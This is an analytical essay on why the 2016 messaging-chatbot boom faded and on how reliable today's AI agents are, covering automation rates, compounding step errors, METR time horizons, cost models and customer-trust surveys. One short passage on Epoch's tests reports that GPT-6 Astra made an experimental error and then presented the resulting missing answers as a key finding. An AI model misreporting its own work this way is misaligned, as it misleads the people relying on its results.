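- **Bots that failed.** In Grudin's version, 70% of Messenger chatbots "were reportedly unable to answer simple questions".

Dice's *Bots* (2017) accidentally gave the figure a fourth meaning. It quoted The Information as saying that bots could fulfil "about 30 percent of requests with human agents", which would mean they failed most of the time even with help. "With" must be an error for "without", since the other retellings use "without" and the original article describes bots as having trouble without human help.

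The differences are large. Suppose customers send 1,000 requests. On the first reading, software completes 300 and passes 700 to employees, who may well satisfy every customer. On the second, 700 customers get nothing. On the third, the number of disappointed customers depends on which bots people used. If 70 bad bots received 10 requests each and 30 good ones received 1,000 each, only 700 of 30,700 requests, or 2.3%, would have gone to a bad bot.

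The evidence supports the first reading, an automation rate of about 30%. It is less certain whether the rate applies to M or to other companies' bots, but the wording of the coverage favours the latter. Nearly all the retellings apply it to bots on Messenger in general, and MediaPost adds that it describes them "in aggregate". The Information's article mentions the outside bots and M separately and reports that both struggled without people.

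However, the figure may describe a test that Facebook ran, with M as part or all of it, and it would be unwise to treat it as the average for every bot on the platform. Dice places the figure "during testing", which is an odd description of thousands of bots that were already open to the public. Facebook employed the people who finished M's requests, so it could easily count those requests, but it would have had more trouble learning when a florist's staff had stepped in. The figure is also identical to the one later reported for M.

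An automation rate of 30% is higher than the rate of about 20% implied by the 2022 figures for company chatbots, which companies went on using. A bank that already pays for a call centre gains something from every request its chatbot completes, whereas Facebook had no such staff before M and had to hire people for the requests that the software could not complete.

Facebook responded by moving away from free conversation. In March 2017 it added a permanent menu to bots and let developers switch off typing, according to The Register's *Confirmed* (2017). It also planned to insert buttons into chats between friends when they seemed to be arranging a meal or buying tickets. Syd Lawrence, whose company made software for building bots, welcomed the menus and said that one customer's bot performed almost 10,000% better than its mobile website at a common task. If he was comparing completion rates,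 the bot did about 100 times as well, so the website's completion rate was at most about 1%. Even if the claim is true, the difference may be due mostly to the website's poor performance.

### Companies that withdrew

Everlane, a clothes retailer and one of Messenger's first partners, is the standard example of a company that gave up on chatbots. In February 2017 it told customers that it would go back to email after "a good couple of years". Facebook had opened its bot platform only ten months earlier, so Everlane must have been on Messenger before then. Dice describes its bot as a channel for notifications. Everlane was therefore largely giving up a way to send messages to customers, so the case is weak evidence about whether people wanted to talk to software.

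The shopping service Spring is often mentioned alongside Everlane, but Digiday reported only that customers found Spring's bot hard to use and less personal than they expected, not that Spring had withdrawn. The article, which argued that brands were cooling on bots, named nine brands or publishers that had built one: Everlane, Spring, Taco Bell, Domino's, Whole Foods, HP, CNN, Mic and 1-800-Flowers. It described only Everlane as having left. Ten months is a short time, and several of the others may have closed their bots later, but one in nine is a much lower rate than the headline suggests.

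The 1-800-Flowers bot had problems even though it stayed available, and a survey that measured only availability would count it as a success. Customers who wrote to the company on Messenger often received two replies in the same thread, one from a bot selling flowers and one from an employee answering the question. A vice president of the company told The Information that the two "kept stepping on one another".

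Janssen, Grützner and Breitner (2021), in *Why do Chatbots fail?*, followed a fixed sample of 103 chatbots in real use to see how many their owners discontinued over 15 months. They then used a review of earlier research and 20 expert interviews to derive 12 factors that decide whether a chatbot succeeds, and presented the results to a focus group of chatbot specialists. The failures they describe have a lot to do with management. Companies released chatbots too early, under pressure from high expectations, and then took them offline because they did not know how to keep testing and improving them.

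This design is far better than collecting anecdotes, because the researchers chose the chatbots before they knew which would close. But with 103 chatbots, the margin of error on any closure rate can be almost 10 percentage points. The study also leaves out chatbots that had closed before it began, so it underrepresents short-lived ones. If companies launched 100 bots every month, half lasting one month and half lasting two years, then after two years 1,250 bots would be running at any time, and only 50 of them, or 4%, would be the short-lived kind. A sample of running bots would therefore include very few short-lived ones, even though they make up half of all launches. Many of the weakest bots from 2016 had presumably gone by 2021, so the study is better evidence about established chatbots than about the first rush.

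### Why bots closed

The closures happened for more varied reasons than "the technology wasn't ready." The cases in this table come from Grudin, except for the news bots and Poncho, which come from a list of failures in *To chat or bot to chat*, an article on the ethics of mental health chatbots.

| Bot | Outcome | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| News organisations' bots, 2016 | Failed | Costly upkeep, poor fit with existing news formats, weak personalisation, little input from journalists |
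| Poncho, weather | Failed | Sent unrelated information and did not understand words such as "weekend" |
| Airline check-in assistant | Closed, though it worked well | Sexual abuse from users |
| Bot with endorsements from small businesses | Closed, though it worked well | Customer base grew too slowly to pay for the team |
| Bot that handled exceptions in a single task | Closed, though it worked well | Years of work to remove humans, then too small a market |
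| Zo, Microsoft's companion bot | Closed after two and a half years | High costs of monitoring, no source of revenue |

Grudin considered the three bots in the middle of the table perfect matches of chatbot to task, and all three closed for reasons other than failing at that task. These cases, which one observer remembered, show that a bot could work and still close, but not how common this was. Zo had more than a million users and 100 million exchanges, but many users left, and those who spent hours talking to it tended to leave sooner.

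Poncho shows the limits of early retention figures as evidence of success. AIMultiple puts its seven-day retention at around 60%, which sounds high, but if Poncho had kept losing 40% of its remaining users every week, 13% would have been left after four weeks. Retention usually falls more slowly after the first days, so the real figure was probably higher, but seven-day retention isn't enough to tell. Poncho also competed with the weather forecast that people could open with one tap on their phones.

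### What lasted

The bots with the best record did one job that customers already understood. Domino's bot, Dom, took pizza orders, and Grudin still called it "long-lived" in 2023. Joe Corr of the advertising agency CP+B told Digiday that bots built around a structured request, such as Domino's, had been easy, and that trouble began when brands tried to make them converse. Taco Bell's bot took group lunch orders in Slack, where the group was already talking. Corr and the agency behind the Taco Bell bot had an interest in saying that well-planned bots work, but Facebook's own retreat to menus also suggests that structured requests worked better than open conversation.

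How much these bots earned is less clear. Grudin suggests that Dom may have attracted sales by making Domino's look technologically advanced, a benefit for the first company to launch a bot but not for the hundredth. A bot's long life shows that its owner was willing to keep paying for it, but not what return it earned.

Two delivery services show how luck and naming affect the record. At the height of the boom, UPS launched a customer service chatbot called Casey, and the United States Postal Service launched one called Virtual Assistant. By 2023 the Postal Service's bot was gone, while UPS still ran its bot but had renamed it Virtual Assistant. A researcher searching for Casey would have wrongly recorded the UPS bot as closed.

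Some surviving chatbots had little to do with chat apps. Bank of America launched its assistant, Erica, in 2018 inside its own banking app, where customers had already signed in. Erica counts as a company chatbot, but it doesn't support the 2016 argument that businesses should move into Messenger because the audience was there.

The firms that made tools for building bots may have done better than the firms that built the bots. Grudin compares the toolmakers with shopkeepers who supplied miners in a gold rush, and names Facebook, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that earned money from tools, platforms and licences. Hugging Face dropped its original product, a chatbot that recognised users' emotions, and began licensing language-processing tools to developers. Pandorabots, an older bot platform, also survived. Failed toolmakers are as easy to forget as failed bots, which weakens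 the comparison. Even so, toolmakers' revenue is poor evidence that their customers were succeeding, because a company pays for the tools whether or not anyone uses its bot.

### Whether "collapse" is the right word

The availability of chatbots did not collapse. Between April and June 2021, the research firm Kantar conducted a telephone survey for the financial services group EOS (2021), interviewing 2,800 decision-makers at companies that serve consumers in 14 European countries. Of these, 65% said their company used chatbots, and another 15% planned to introduce one within five years. Kantar interviewed 200 people in each country, so Slovenia counts for as much as Germany in the total, and 65% is not an estimate for Europe as a whole. Even so, the survey and the rising count on Messenger contradict the idea that companies gave up on chatbots.

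"Collapse" fits the original ambition much better. Facebook spent two years trying to get people to shop through Messenger, with little success, before it turned to buttons in early 2017. Its assistant, M, went from buying gifts to suggesting stickers. Google announced Allo, a chat app with a built-in assistant, in 2016. The Ringer reported that a year later it was not among the 400 most downloaded apps on either iPhone or Android. Apps survived, and the large platforms lost interest in replacing them. People say that most of the effort was abandoned within two years, and the attempt to replace apps is the part for which the evidence is good.

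There was little chatbot use to collapse. Gartner's later customer surveys found low use, but no measurement shows that it had been higher in 2017.

The retreat was also gradual. Press coverage lagged behind it by more than a year, and the number of bots did not reflect it at all. In September 2016, five months after the launch, Marcus said publicly that bots had been overhyped and that the two weeks developers had been given before launch were probably too few. Researchers inside Facebook were revising their estimate for M in the same year. Yet the technology news site TechCrunch ran 14 excited articles about chatbots in the last five months of 2017, by Grudin's count, and the number of bots on Messenger was still growing in 2019.

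## Testing capability and reliability

The most common explanation for the retreat from messaging bots, that the software was not good enough, is partly true but combines two faults that a forecaster should separate. The software may have lacked capability, meaning it could not do a task at all, or reliability, meaning it could not do the task nearly every time. A bot that books the right table seven times in ten is capable of booking tables, but few restaurants would let it manage reservations.

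If a bot with a 70% chance of completing a booking makes five independent attempts at it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.8% (1 − 0.3⁵), and the chance that all five succeed is 17% (0.7⁵). One success is enough for a presenter on stage, but a business whose customers each try once needs nearly every attempt to work.

### The user studies of 2016 to 2018

*Like Having a Really Bad PA* (Luger and Sellen, 2016) reports interviews with 14 people who used voice assistants such as Siri in everyday life. Their expectations differed greatly from how the assistants worked, and they had trouble judging how intelligent an assistant was or what it could do.

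For *Evaluating and Informing the Design of Chatbots* (2018), Jain and colleagues had 16 first-time chatbot users try eight Facebook Messenger bots over several sessions, then analysed the chat logs and interviewed the participants. Participants preferred bots that either conversed naturally or made engaging use of the back-and-forth of messaging. The paper advises developers to make a bot's abilities clear, keep track of the context and handle failures better, which suggests that many of the eight did these things badly.

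Samples this small can reveal problems but are poor at measuring how common they are. If a fault affects one user in ten, a study of 16 people has an 81% chance of including someone who runs into it, but it cannot distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 25%. Neither study separates capability from reliability, because a user who gets a useless answer can't tell whether the bot could never have handled the request or just failed this time.

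The typical length of a conversation allows a rough estimate of how reliably bots handled each exchange. Grudin puts the length at one to three exchanges for voice assistants and three to seven for bots built around one task. If a bot finished 30% of its requests, as Facebook's reportedly did, and every exchange had to go right, then it failed most requests despite handling each exchange correctly between 67% of the time (for three exchanges) and 84% (for seven).

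### The exception problem

Facebook planned to automate the requests that M's trainers completed. According to Grudin, the plan failed because there were too many exceptions. Common requests are easy to script, but the rare ones are numerous and each needs new work.

An invented example shows how quickly the scripting work grows. A bot receives 10,000 kinds of request, and a developer takes one day to script each kind. The second most common kind arrives half as often as the most common, the third most common arrives a third as often, and so on. Word frequencies in most languages roughly follow the same pattern.

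| Kinds scripted | Developer days | Share of requests covered |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 30% |
| 100 | 100 | 53% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 76% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100% |

Covering the first 30% of requests takes ten days of work, and covering the last 24% takes 9,000 days. A team that extrapolated from its first month would badly underestimate the remaining work.

Software that learns from examples instead of following scripts has the same problem. If it needs 100 examples of each kind of request, it will have enough for the most common kind after about 1,000 requests, for the hundredth most common after about 98,000, and for the rarest after nearly 10 million. Facebook's estimate of the data M needed rose over a similar range, but the estimate covered only restaurant bookings, and Facebook never published how often M received each kind of request, so the similarity is only suggestive.

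Language models removed much of this work because they can interpret "my crib" as an address without a developer specifying it. The exceptions that remain come from the company's side. If a diner asks for a deposit back because of a death in the family, an agent can interpret the message correctly and still have no tool for issuing refunds, or no instruction about when the restaurant makes allowances. Someone has to provide both, which still takes work for each exception but no longer for each way of phrasing it.

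### The arithmetic of long tasks

AI agents take on longer tasks than messaging bots did, so small error rates matter more. If each step succeeds with probability p and the steps are independent, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Raising an agent's success rate on single steps from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on a test of those steps, but it turns an agent that usually fails at a 100-step task into one that usually succeeds. Progress can therefore seem slow for years and then sudden, and forecasters who look only at completed long tasks will tend to notice it late.

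The formula is too pessimistic about agents that can correct themselves. Let d be the probability that an agent notices a failed step, and let it retry once. The success rate per step becomes:

p + (1 − p) × d × p

With p at 95% and d at 80%, this gives 98.8%, and the chance of finishing ten steps rises from 60% to 89%. With p at 99%, the chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 81%. More retries add little, because they can't fix errors the agent never notices. Errors are easy to detect in programming, where faulty code often crashes or fails a test. They are much harder to detect when an agent books the wrong Friday, because the booking system accepts either date. Retrying also doesn't help after a step the agent cannot undo, such as emailing a customer.

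Companies have coped partly by keeping tasks short. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), based on 20 case studies and a survey of 306 practitioners, found that 68% of the agents ran for at most ten steps before a person had to step in. Models have improved a great deal in the year since, so the limit is probably higher now.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, runs each model six times on every task. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If each attempt had independently had a 50% chance of success, only about 3% of tasks would have produced six identical results.

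An agent's failures depend heavily on which task it gets. Repeated attempts will not help if the model can't do the task. But a company that can identify in advance the third of tasks the agent does reliably can hand those over and keep the rest, which makes the agent more valuable than you would expect from its average success rate.

### When an unreliable bot pays for itself

A bot with human backup can save money well before it is reliable. Let the cost of an employee handling one request be 1. The bot costs b per request, whether or not it succeeds. It completes a share a of requests, the automation rate. When it fails, an employee takes over at a cost of 1 + k, where k is a surcharge for reading the conversation so far and starting again with an impatient customer. The average cost per request is then:

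b + (1 − a)(1 + k)

The bot pays if this is less than 1, which rearranges to:

a > (b + k) / (1 + k)

With b at 0.1, the automation rate must exceed 25% to save money if k is 0.2, and 36% if k is 0.4. The 30% reported for M falls between the two. At that rate, a firm with the lower surcharge would cut its costs by 6%, while a firm with the higher one would raise them by 8%. The break-even surcharge is about 0.29. Two companies could therefore have correctly reached opposite conclusions about the same software with a 30% automation rate, depending on how smoothly it handed over conversations. Hardly anyone reported that detail.

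This calculation overstates the saving if the bot makes mistakes, because it assumes that everything the bot completes is right. Suppose the bot now completes 60% of requests, including 5% of all requests that it gets wrong without anyone noticing at the time. With b at 0.1 and k at 0.2, the average cost without errors would be 0.58, a saving of 42%. If each unnoticed error costs five times as much as handling a request without the bot, the saving shrinks to 17%. If it costs ten times as much, the company spends 8% more than it would without the bot. The cost of an error ranges from almost nothing for a wrong answer about opening hours to possibly thousands of times the price of a phone call for a wrong answer about whether an insurance policy covers an operation.

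For work of that kind, a person has to check everything. Suppose checking costs v and the person redoes any unacceptable result from scratch. The total cost is b + v + (1 − a), so the agent saves money when a exceeds b + v. If the agent costs a tenth as much as a person and checking takes a fifth as long as doing the work, the agent only needs to get more than 30% of tasks right. If checking takes as long as doing the work, the agent can never save money. Agents should therefore spread early among experts who can judge results quickly, even while the failure rate is high.

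The value of b depends on the model as well as the task. Anthropic's strongest public model cost an average of $26.54 per task in one company's benchmark tests (O’Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*). At that price, b is 0.1 only for a task that would cost $265 if a person did it, so a shop answering questions about parcels needs a much cheaper model.

### How long a task agents can complete

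METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of what agents can do. METR pays skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours, which the agent usually finishes several times faster.

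Horizons have grown very quickly since August 2025, when GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In January Cotra, who now works at METR, had forecast 24 hours for the end of 2026, and by March she considered her forecasts for software much too conservative. METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Growing from GPT-5's horizon to 40 hours takes about 4.1 doublings, or 15 months at that pace, so Faisal's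 two figures are consistent.

The recent estimates are imprecise. Opus 4.6's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks were long enough to challenge it. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and the November update added longer tasks.

Reliability is far behind capability. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, puts GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes, less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. Those two points fix the slope of METR's curve, so the curve can be extended to higher success rates. The third column of the table is for a model with a 40-hour horizon, assuming its curve has the same slope. The last column shows how long the horizon at each success rate would trail the 50% horizon if the doubling time stayed at 3.6 months.

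| Success rate | GPT-5 | Model with a 40-hour horizon | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 h 17 min | 40 hours | – |
| 80% | 25 min | 7.3 hours | 9 months |
| 95% | 4 min | 65 min | 19 months |
| 99% | 30 seconds | 9 min | 29 months |

The bottom two rows are extrapolations. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It does expect the trend at high reliability to be similar. As a rough guide, when agents can do a task half the time, a forecaster can expect it to take another year or two before they can do it almost every time.

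The curve may also have the wrong shape for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take about 2 minutes for people and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model is also not much more reliable on a 4-minute task than on a 25-minute one, so GPT-5's true 95% horizon may be shorter than the table suggests. Many customer service requests take an employee between 2 and 30 minutes. If they resemble software tasks in this respect, which nobody has shown, the length of a call is a poor guide to whether an agent can handle it.

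Unlike most work, METR's tasks have clear instructions and a result that a program can check. Its human testers know as little about the background as a new employee would, so they take longer than someone who knows the project. The November update included some tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

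### Results on real work

Customer service tests that repeat each task most closely match what companies need, but the best-known results are old. *τ-bench* (2024) gave agents simulated customers, tools and a company's policies. GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed fewer than half the tasks. It succeeded on all eight attempts at fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks. GPT-4o is now several generations behind, so these results are useful mainly as an example of how to measure reliability.

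More recent evidence comes from AI companies' own staff. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement also describes researchers using coding agents throughout the day. In November, the company published success rates. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that, without human help, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running trained models.

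The two announcements are compatible because the first is about capability and the second is about reliability. Agents that sometimes finish several days' work can also fail at half of the jobs that take an afternoon. The backup formula helps explain why researchers still use them so heavily. With the invented costs above, if an expert checks the agent's work, it needs to succeed only 30% of the time. The 46% success rate is well above that threshold, though the 25% rate on complex coding is below it.

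Real work nevertheless looks much harder than METR's tasks. A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, compared with a working week on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison at 80% success. It estimates from benchmark scores that the best models should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

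The gap is probably smaller than that. Naam derived the 26.7 hours from an index of many benchmarks, not from METR's tests, and when he compares the same models on both sides, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. Some real tasks may also be impossible for anyone, as Naam acknowledges. If 15% of the tasks at OpenAI were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. But even a gap of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace, so a forecaster who treats benchmark horizons as a measure of real work will be early by about that much. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied, which would make the wait longer.

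Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on 11 of its employees' tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the output by the standard they would apply to a colleague. In October, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

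Hong and colleagues call a score of 65% "still a failed task", because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those results if an employee had submitted it, so the score is not an automation rate. The errors could also be hard to spot from the write-up alone. In one pilot experiment, Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities.

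In the next round, less than a month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that Fable 5.2 scored 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. If the rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in weeks. Epoch had already dropped one basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and it now partly automates that step. When tasks are removed once a model can do them, the remaining ones always look out of reach, so the finding that no model met the employee standard understates progress. Epoch's work is also unusual, and 11 tasks from one employer are weak evidence of how agents would perform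 in a call centre or an accounts department.

Tests of routine office work show wider differences between models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes a task, while an earlier model scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. It advertises Astra for jobs such as filling in online forms and updating customer records. A newer benchmark, ORGWorld, puts agents through simulated nine-hour workdays in which their duties change and they must follow the organisation's rules. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that, of 18 models tested, Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 completed less than 20%.

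The pⁿ formula converts Fable 5.2's score to an hourly success rate of about 96%, and the score of a model at 20% to about 84%. A company that tried both models for an hour might see little difference. But over a week of five such days, even Fable 5.2 would have only a 16% chance of completing every day without a failure.

### Which limits of 2016 remain

For ordinary text requests, agents no longer have some of the old chatbots' limits. Unexpected wording doesn't stop them, and they can handle tasks that run well beyond the seven exchanges of a typical messaging bot. A forecast that agents will fail because customers phrase things oddly is based on a fault that has largely been fixed.

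The remaining limits vary by task:

| Type of task | What still limits agents |
|---|---|
| Short requests with a result that is easy to check, such as booking a table or tracking a parcel | Missing tools or permissions |
| Long tasks with automatic checks, such as much of programming | Reliability, though expert users can tolerate a high failure rate |
| Requests where a mistake is costly and hard to notice, such as advice on insurance cover | Reliability, because a person must check every result |
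| Open-ended work, such as choosing a research direction | Capability |

The explanation that the software was not good enough therefore fits 2016 better than the present, and it is incomplete even for 2016. Some of the bots that closed had worked well, and the much better software of recent years has not raised customers' use of company chatbots. Many companies may still be running old or cheap models, so weak software could still be part of the reason. But software has long been able to track a parcel, and if people still prefer to phone, the reason must lie partly with the customers or the companies.

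## Testing whether people will hand over the task

A customer who could track a parcel through a chatbot but phones instead may not trust the software. If enough customers avoid chatbots for this reason, better models will do little to raise use until trust improves. Most of the evidence comes from surveys of what people say they would do, and stated use can be several times higher than actual use. Experiments and records of past behaviour are more informative.

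### Disclosing that the seller is a bot

The best-known experiment on trust in bots, *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo et al., 2019), randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to an unsolicited sales call from either a bot or a human worker. The calls were tightly scripted and offered loan renewals. A bot that did not identify itself sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling customers before the conversation that the caller was a bot cut purchase rates by more than 79.7%.

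That fall is relative, so if the undisclosed bot sold to 20 customers in 100, the disclosed bot would sell to about four and an inexperienced worker to five. Disclosure therefore reduced the bot's sales from the level of a proficient worker to roughly that of an inexperienced one.

The bot was equally competent whether or not customers knew it was a bot, but those who knew were curt and considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. This is good evidence that distrust can reduce use even when a bot works. Disclosure had a weaker effect when it came late and when customers had used AI before. But companies can't rely on hiding the bot, because the EU's AI Act has imposed disclosure duties on such systems since August 2026.

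The closest later study to use a language model found almost no difference in conversion between a disclosed AI and human staff. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) tested a sales agent called Javo on 100 websites between May and September 2026. On 20 sites where employees already answered chats, it randomly assigned visitors either to those employees or to Javo, which introduced itself as an AI. Among visitors who started a chat, 11.26% of those assigned to Javo and 11.20% of those assigned to employees bought, booked or became a qualified sales lead. The 95% confidence interval for the relative difference ran from −5% to +6%, far from a fall of 80%.

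The results warrant caution because Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo and reports no independent statistical review. The comparison also leaves out anyone who saw the AI label and decided not to chat, whereas Luo and colleagues called people who had not chosen to talk to anyone. The revenue figures are also surprising. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent and by 16.9% compared with a leading general-purpose model in the same chat window. This implies that revenue per visitor was about 6% lower with the general-purpose model than with no agent (1.100 / 1.169 = 0.94), even though only 8% of visitors wrote to it.

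Tannenbaum also cites a 2025 experiment by Fang and colleagues, in which a generative AI chatbot that answered shoppers' questions raised sales on a large retail platform by 16.3%. The experiment compared the chatbot with no service, so human staff might have sold more.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested a different kind of disclosure by showing some shoppers labels warning that the AI was promoting certain products. The labels appeared to give little protection. When the researchers later explained the manipulation in full, the sales rate in the labelled group fell by 5 percentage points, almost exactly as much as in groups that had seen no label. This suggests that people will follow an AI's advice even after a warning, but the labels warned about advertising, so the result does not measure the penalty for being a bot.

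The 80% penalty is therefore a poor estimate for chats that customers start themselves. It may still apply to unsolicited sales calls, which none of the later experiments tested.

### What customers say and do about company chatbots

Gartner's early 2026 survey also shows how far willingness and behaviour can diverge. In it, 7% of customers had used a chatbot for their latest service problem, while 49% said they would have used one if the company had provided it.

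Part of the gap exists because some willing customers had no chatbot to use. If chatbots were available at 54% of companies, the 2022 figure, about 26% of customers would have been willing and able to use one (0.49 × 0.54), and just over a quarter of those would have used one. If every company had a chatbot, that share would be one in seven. Under either assumption, most customers who were willing and able to use a chatbot chose another channel.

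Eric Keller, the Gartner analyst who presented the results, blames earlier chatbots that misunderstood customers, gave generic answers or made it harder to reach a person. Other survey answers fit his explanation. Gartner (2026) found that 87% considered access to a human essential when companies use generative AI for service, while 50% said such AI made their interactions easier. Customers unwilling to deal with AI most often said that being able to switch to a human might change their minds. Many customers seem to object less to AI than to being unable to get past it to a person. But respondents give up nothing by asking for a human in a survey, so the 87% doesn't show how many would insist on one if the AI solved their problem.

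The strongest evidence against a general distrust of AI is that people in the same survey used general assistants three times as often as company chatbots. People who distrusted AI as such would avoid both. They used the assistants for around 21% of recent service problems, and Gartner found that this use had nearly doubled in a year.

The difference may depend on whose interests the software serves. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (Tannenbaum, 2026) cites research by Farmer and Harding showing that when a profit motive is obvious, people can be willing to pay less for a product recommended by an AI than for one recommended by a human. Habit or better software could also explain the difference, and Gartner's survey cannot separate these explanations.

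The threefold finding is also better evidence that customers will take advice from AI than that they will let it act for them. Asking ChatGPT how to reset a router requires little trust, and Keller notes that customers still go to the company for transactions and account information. Of the customers who use generative AI, 58% said it had completed a task on their behalf. But "a task" could mean placing an order or just drafting a complaint, so the share who have let AI act for them with a company is probably lower.

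### How failures drive users away

Only 27% of customers told Gartner they would be willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience. A simple model shows what that would do to use. Suppose a share f of uses fail, everyone returns after a success, and 27% return after a failure. Each use then loses 0.73f of the remaining customers, and the share left after n uses is:

(1 − 0.73f)ⁿ

| Failure rate | Left after 5 uses | Left after 20 uses | Average number of uses before leaving |
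|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 29% | 0.7% | 4.6 |
| 5% | 83% | 48% | 27 |
| 1% | 96% | 86% | 137 |

A chatbot that works 70% of the time can save money (see the earlier break-even calculation) but still lose most of its users after a few contacts. A forecast that assumes constant use as the automation rate rises would not account for this loss.

The 27% is the share of people who said they would return after a failure, but people may be more forgiving when the alternative is 20 minutes on hold. If 60% actually returned after each failure, 53% of users would remain after five uses at a 30% failure rate, instead of 29%.

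The model also assumes that uses are independent and that every customer faces the same failure rate. In practice, some customers have harder problems than others. Suppose half have simple problems that fail 5% of the time and half have difficult problems that fail 55% of the time. The average is still 30%, but 45% of customers remain after five uses, and more than nine in ten of them have simple problems. The failure rate among those who remain is only about 9%. A company could report this drop as a great improvement in its chatbot, even though the software had not changed and the dissatisfied customers had left.

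Someone who contacts a company twice a year would take two and a half years to use its chatbot five times, and a customer who gave up on the chatbot in 2023 may never find out that the company has since installed a better model. People can try a general assistant on something new every day, so they notice improvements much sooner. This could help explain why use of company chatbots has stayed flat while models improved, though Gartner's surveys do not test it.

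### Handing over money

Press coverage of agentic commerce often contrasts using AI to shop with paying through it. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reported that 54% of American adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions.

The 54% comes from a Morning Consult survey in the autumn of 2026, and the 23% from a Harris Poll of 2,065 Americans in May, published by Visa (2026). Both surveys were for Visa, the payments company, but they were separate, so the 31-point gap does not describe one group of people. It is also unclear what the 54% measures. Money Talks News' *Is AI This Holiday Shopping Season’s Secret Santa?* (2026) reports that 54% were comfortable with AI suggesting gift ideas. Two questions may have produced the same number, or one account may have confused willingness with use.

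Two further surveys show how much the answer depends on the question. *Tech companies want AI to shop for you* (Sataua, 2026) reported a Bank of America survey in which 72% of Americans did not plan to use AI for holiday shopping. The *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (PYMNTS Intelligence, 2026), which Visa commissioned, surveyed 5,241 consumers in the United States, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates.

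| What people said | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Would let AI help with holiday shopping | 65% | Money Talks News |
| Plan to use AI for holiday shopping | At most 28% | Sataua |
| Would let an agent search and compare products | 56% | PYMNTS Intelligence |
| Would let an agent start a purchase, with their approval to finish | 44% | PYMNTS Intelligence |
| Would give an agent their saved payment details | 35% | PYMNTS Intelligence |
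| Trust generative AI to handle payments | 23% | Visa |
| Trust Visa to handle payments made through an agent | 61% | Visa |
| Would give an agent full autonomy | 6% | PYMNTS Intelligence |

The first two rows are compatible, because someone can be willing to let AI help without planning to ask it. The second question is the better guide for forecasting use this season, but it measures only intentions, and the bank had no data on whether people were using AI less.

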